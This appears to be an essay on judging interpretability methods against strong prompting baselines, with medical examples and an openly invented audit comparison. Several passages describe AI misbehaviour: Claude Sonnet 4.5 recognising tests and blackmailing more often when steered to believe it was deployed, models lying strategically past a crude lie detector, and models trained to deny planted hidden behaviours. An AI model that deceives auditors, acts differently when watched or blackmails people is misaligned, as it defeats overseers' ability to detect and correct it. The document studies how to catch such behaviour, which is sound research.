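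Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could count as a way of evaluating models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a test could prove wrong. A reproducible claim holds up across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and a predictive claim specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

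One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form for "doctor". Suppose that one neuron makes it choose the masculine, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could stand for "doctor", which would mean that the model is biased, or for "man", which would not. Both readings fit every training example. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor can distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if it stands for "doctor" and inactive if it stands for "man".

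Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate SAEs as failing on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the training data. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements, but the standards are useful for judging explanations that have no obvious simple baseline.

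### Gaming, curiosity and late rewards

A method can also succeed on a proxy task without serving the long-term goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal. This is hard when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Testing a finished method on tasks designed by people who didn't help develop it would at least expose the cruder failures.

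In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends trying to understand models fully. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also argues that full understanding should remain useful when models change, because researchers would know why a safety method worked and what might break it.

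Gao thinks this research can measure its progress without proxy tasks. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though in models that researchers trained from scratch to be simple. But every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests available. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because a complete answer to any question about a model has to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

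*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the Google DeepMind post with the history of Venetian glassmaking. It argues for curiosity-driven research because we do not yet know which techniques will turn out to be useful. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its own team disagrees about how much of it there should be, but it claims that too many researchers already prefer such work. That is a judgement about how to divide a field's effort, and comparing methods cannot settle it.

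Exploration can also raise questions nobody had thought to ask. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Jack Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Making the blackmail rate the target from the start would have been a mistake. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so a search for the vector that produced the most blackmail might have found one that caused bad behaviour directly. Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind similarly suggests that other researchers explore freely for about two weeks, then make a prediction and test it.

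If every early idea had to beat prompting, some useful projects would end too soon, so baselines matter most once someone recommends an interpretability method for a particular task.

### A serious attempt at prompting

Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call this "grading on a curve" in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want methods compared with prompting and light fine-tuning, and credited only with what they add to these baselines. Weak prompts would make this comparison unreliable by overstating what a method adds.

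Holtzman and Tan distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that gets the best result, from prompt science, which varies prompts to test a claim about the model. For instance, researchers found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" improved models' answers to maths problems. Further prompts could refute this claim, which led to today's reasoning models.

Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for, while interpretability has largely confirmed what researchers already suspected. Nanda's experience with SAEs suggests the opposite, and neither side has counted the cases. Most of Holtzman and Tan's examples are abilities, which a model has no reason to hide. They write that language models do not suffer from observer effects, meaning that being watched does not change how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests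 shows that this is no longer true.

Critics of prompting point out that tiny changes in wording can change the results. Holtzman and Tan see this sensitivity as information about what influences the model. It also makes a single prompt a poor baseline. If ten reasonable wordings reveal a hidden behaviour in anywhere from 30 to 60 percent of models, a tool that scores 50 percent could look much better or somewhat worse than prompting, depending on which wording the researcher chose.

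### What weak baselines hid in medicine

Medical researchers have already seen weak baselines make complex methods look better than they are. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) examined five well-cited projects that used machine learning to predict patients' outcomes, and compared four of the complex models with properly tuned simpler ones, mainly logistic regression.

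One project used a complex neural network to predict which of about 29,000 people with COVID-19 would die. The network had an AUC of about 0.7 and was right more than 90 percent of the time. But only 1.83 percent of the patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 98 percent of the time. The original researchers had compared the network with simpler models, but hadn't adjusted those models for how rare deaths were. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave each death more weight in the fitting, logistic regression reached an AUC of about 0.83 and caught one and a half times as many of the deaths as the network.

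Another project predicted heart disease with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and reported 96 percent accuracy. In the reanalysis, a similar network classified 90 percent of patients correctly and logistic regression 87 percent. The data covered only 303 patients, with a tenth set aside for testing, so the three-point gap is roughly one patient. On patients from other hospitals, logistic regression was more accurate, at 74 percent versus 70, but raised more false alarms.

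For predicting deaths after stomach surgery, the complex model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.75. A fourth project, on predicting COVID-19 test results, had published no baseline, and logistic regression did almost as well. The fifth was a competition to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using data from two hospitals. The winning team's AUC on those data was 0.868. At a third hospital, the top five teams all scored below zero on the organisers' measure of clinical usefulness.

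These examples show that leaving out a baseline, or forgetting to tune it, can hide that a simple model would be enough. They also show that success on familiar data may not carry over to a new hospital. But five chosen examples can't show how common these problems are.

### A protocol for comparing tools

A test should start with the decision the tool is meant to improve, such as whether to delay a model's release. Orgad and colleagues count an insight as actionable only if it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. The decision also determines which metrics to use. A company that can investigate only a few warnings a month needs to know how many bad models a tool catches at a low false-alarm rate, which average accuracy does not show. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) likewise recommends reporting several measures, including worst-case error,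 as well as separate results for important groups of cases.

Both sides should then get the same budget of time and computing, because almost any method improves with more of either. The budget has to include the resources used to build the tool. If building the tool takes F, it is good for N audits, and each audit takes c to run, the total per audit is F/N + c. An SAE that a company uses every day may therefore take few resources per audit, while the same SAE would take a great deal if it were used for only one. The questioning side should be able to spend the same total on more prompts, more samples or a better investigator.

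Spending the same money on both methods doesn't make a comparison fair if one gets months of tuning and the other gets an afternoon. Kantamneni and colleagues found that stronger ordinary probes removed much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes. The safest arrangement is to have advocates of each method tune it for the same number of hours, and then to test the results on models that neither side has seen.

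Fresh models matter because the best score among many versions of a tool is partly luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions on 40 models, and each version has a true success rate of 50 percent at finding the hidden behaviour. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 65 percent. The score of a rival method tried only once isn't inflated in this way.

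The target models should differ in how truthfully they explain themselves, since this can decide which method wins. In *Pando*, asking the model beat the best gradient method by 2.4 points when explanations were truthful and lost to it by 5.6 points when they were false. If a fraction t of the models explain themselves falsely, the two methods tie when 2.4(1 − t) = 5.6t, which gives t = 0.3. An experimenter could therefore make either method win by choosing the mixture. Reporting results separately for each group prevents this and lets readers apply their own estimate of t.

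The comparison should also include crude internal methods, such as a class-average probe, a simple steering vector or ordinary gradients. Otherwise, a study may credit an elaborate tool with an advantage that comes merely from access to the activations.

Controls show whether a tool's output depends on what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs from trained models, both on reconstructing activations and on how well a language model could describe their features. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model uses. Heap and colleagues want such controls to become routine.

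A scrambled control suits audits better. The auditor unknowingly gets the tool's output for a different model. Some of the tool's benefit could remain, because any text about a model's possible secrets may give the auditor ideas or encourage further questions. Only the benefit that disappears under this control can come from the target model's activations.

Researchers should also vary how they train the target models. In AuditBench, the ranking of tools depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. For a fair test, researchers would start with several different models, plant behaviours using several training methods, and include models with nothing planted so that false alarms count against a tool.

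Total scores don't show how much the methods overlap, so researchers should report how much the tool adds to questioning the model, which behaviours only one method finds, and what resources each method requires. They should record the equivalence margin, the number of targets and the main comparisons before anyone sees the results.

### One comparison with invented numbers

A company has $200 to spend on auditing each new version of its model. It could spend it all on questioning the model, or spend part of it on an activation-to-text tool. Training the tool costs $30,000, or $100 per audit if the company uses it for 300 audits, as it expects to. Running the tool costs another $40 per audit, which leaves $60 for questions. If the company did only 30 audits, training alone would cost $1,000 per audit, far more than the budget.

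The tool also requires giving auditors access to the model's weights, which is a security risk. The company therefore decides in advance that the tool must find at least 8 more hidden behaviours per 100 models to be worth using. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above 8, the company concludes that the tool is better. If the interval lies entirely between −8 and 8, it concludes that the two methods are equivalent, and if the interval lies entirely below −8, that the tool is worse. Any other result leaves the question undecided.

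The test uses 600 models, each with a different planted behaviour, made from several original models with several training methods. A third are trained to describe their behaviour truthfully, a third are trained to deny it, and a third get no training in explaining themselves. Two teams spend the same number of hours tuning their methods on other models.

| Training in explanation | Found by questions alone | Found with the tool | Difference in points | 90% interval | Verdict |
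|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 168 of 200 | 164 of 200 | −2 | −6 to 2 | Equivalent |
| None | 120 of 200 | 134 of 200 | 7 | 1 to 13 | Undecided |
| Denial | 60 of 200 | 104 of 200 | 22 | 15 to 29 | Better |

Among the models that deny their behaviour, 60 behaviours were found only with the tool and 16 only with questions alone, a difference of 44 out of 200, or 22 points. The standard error is √(76 − 44²/200)/200, or 4.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a 90% interval of 22 ± 6.7 points.

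The result for models without training in explanation is statistically significant, but the benefit might be smaller than the company needs. Collecting enough data to find out would be slow, because narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 8,000 models if the difference stayed at 7 points. The average gain of 9 points over all 600 models is of little use, because the company made the three groups equal in size only for convenience.

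The company then looks at the controls for the models that deny their behaviour. With scrambled output from the tool, auditors found 58 behaviours instead of 104, so the benefit came from the targets' activations. Auditors who used a simple honesty steering vector and spent the rest of the money on questions found 100. They found 20 behaviours only with the tool and 16 only with steering. The difference is 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7, so the two methods are equivalent. For models that deny their behaviour, looking inside is better than asking, but the company has no reason to pay $30,000 for the tool.

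Steering also raised more false alarms than questioning, 14 against 10 on 200 models with nothing planted. Suppose that 20 of the next 1,000 versions have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Questioning would find about 6 of them and raise about 49 false alarms, while steering would find about 10 and raise about 69. Steering would therefore add about five false alarms for each extra model it found, and the company would have to decide whether five fruitless investigations are worse than releasing one model with a hidden behaviour.
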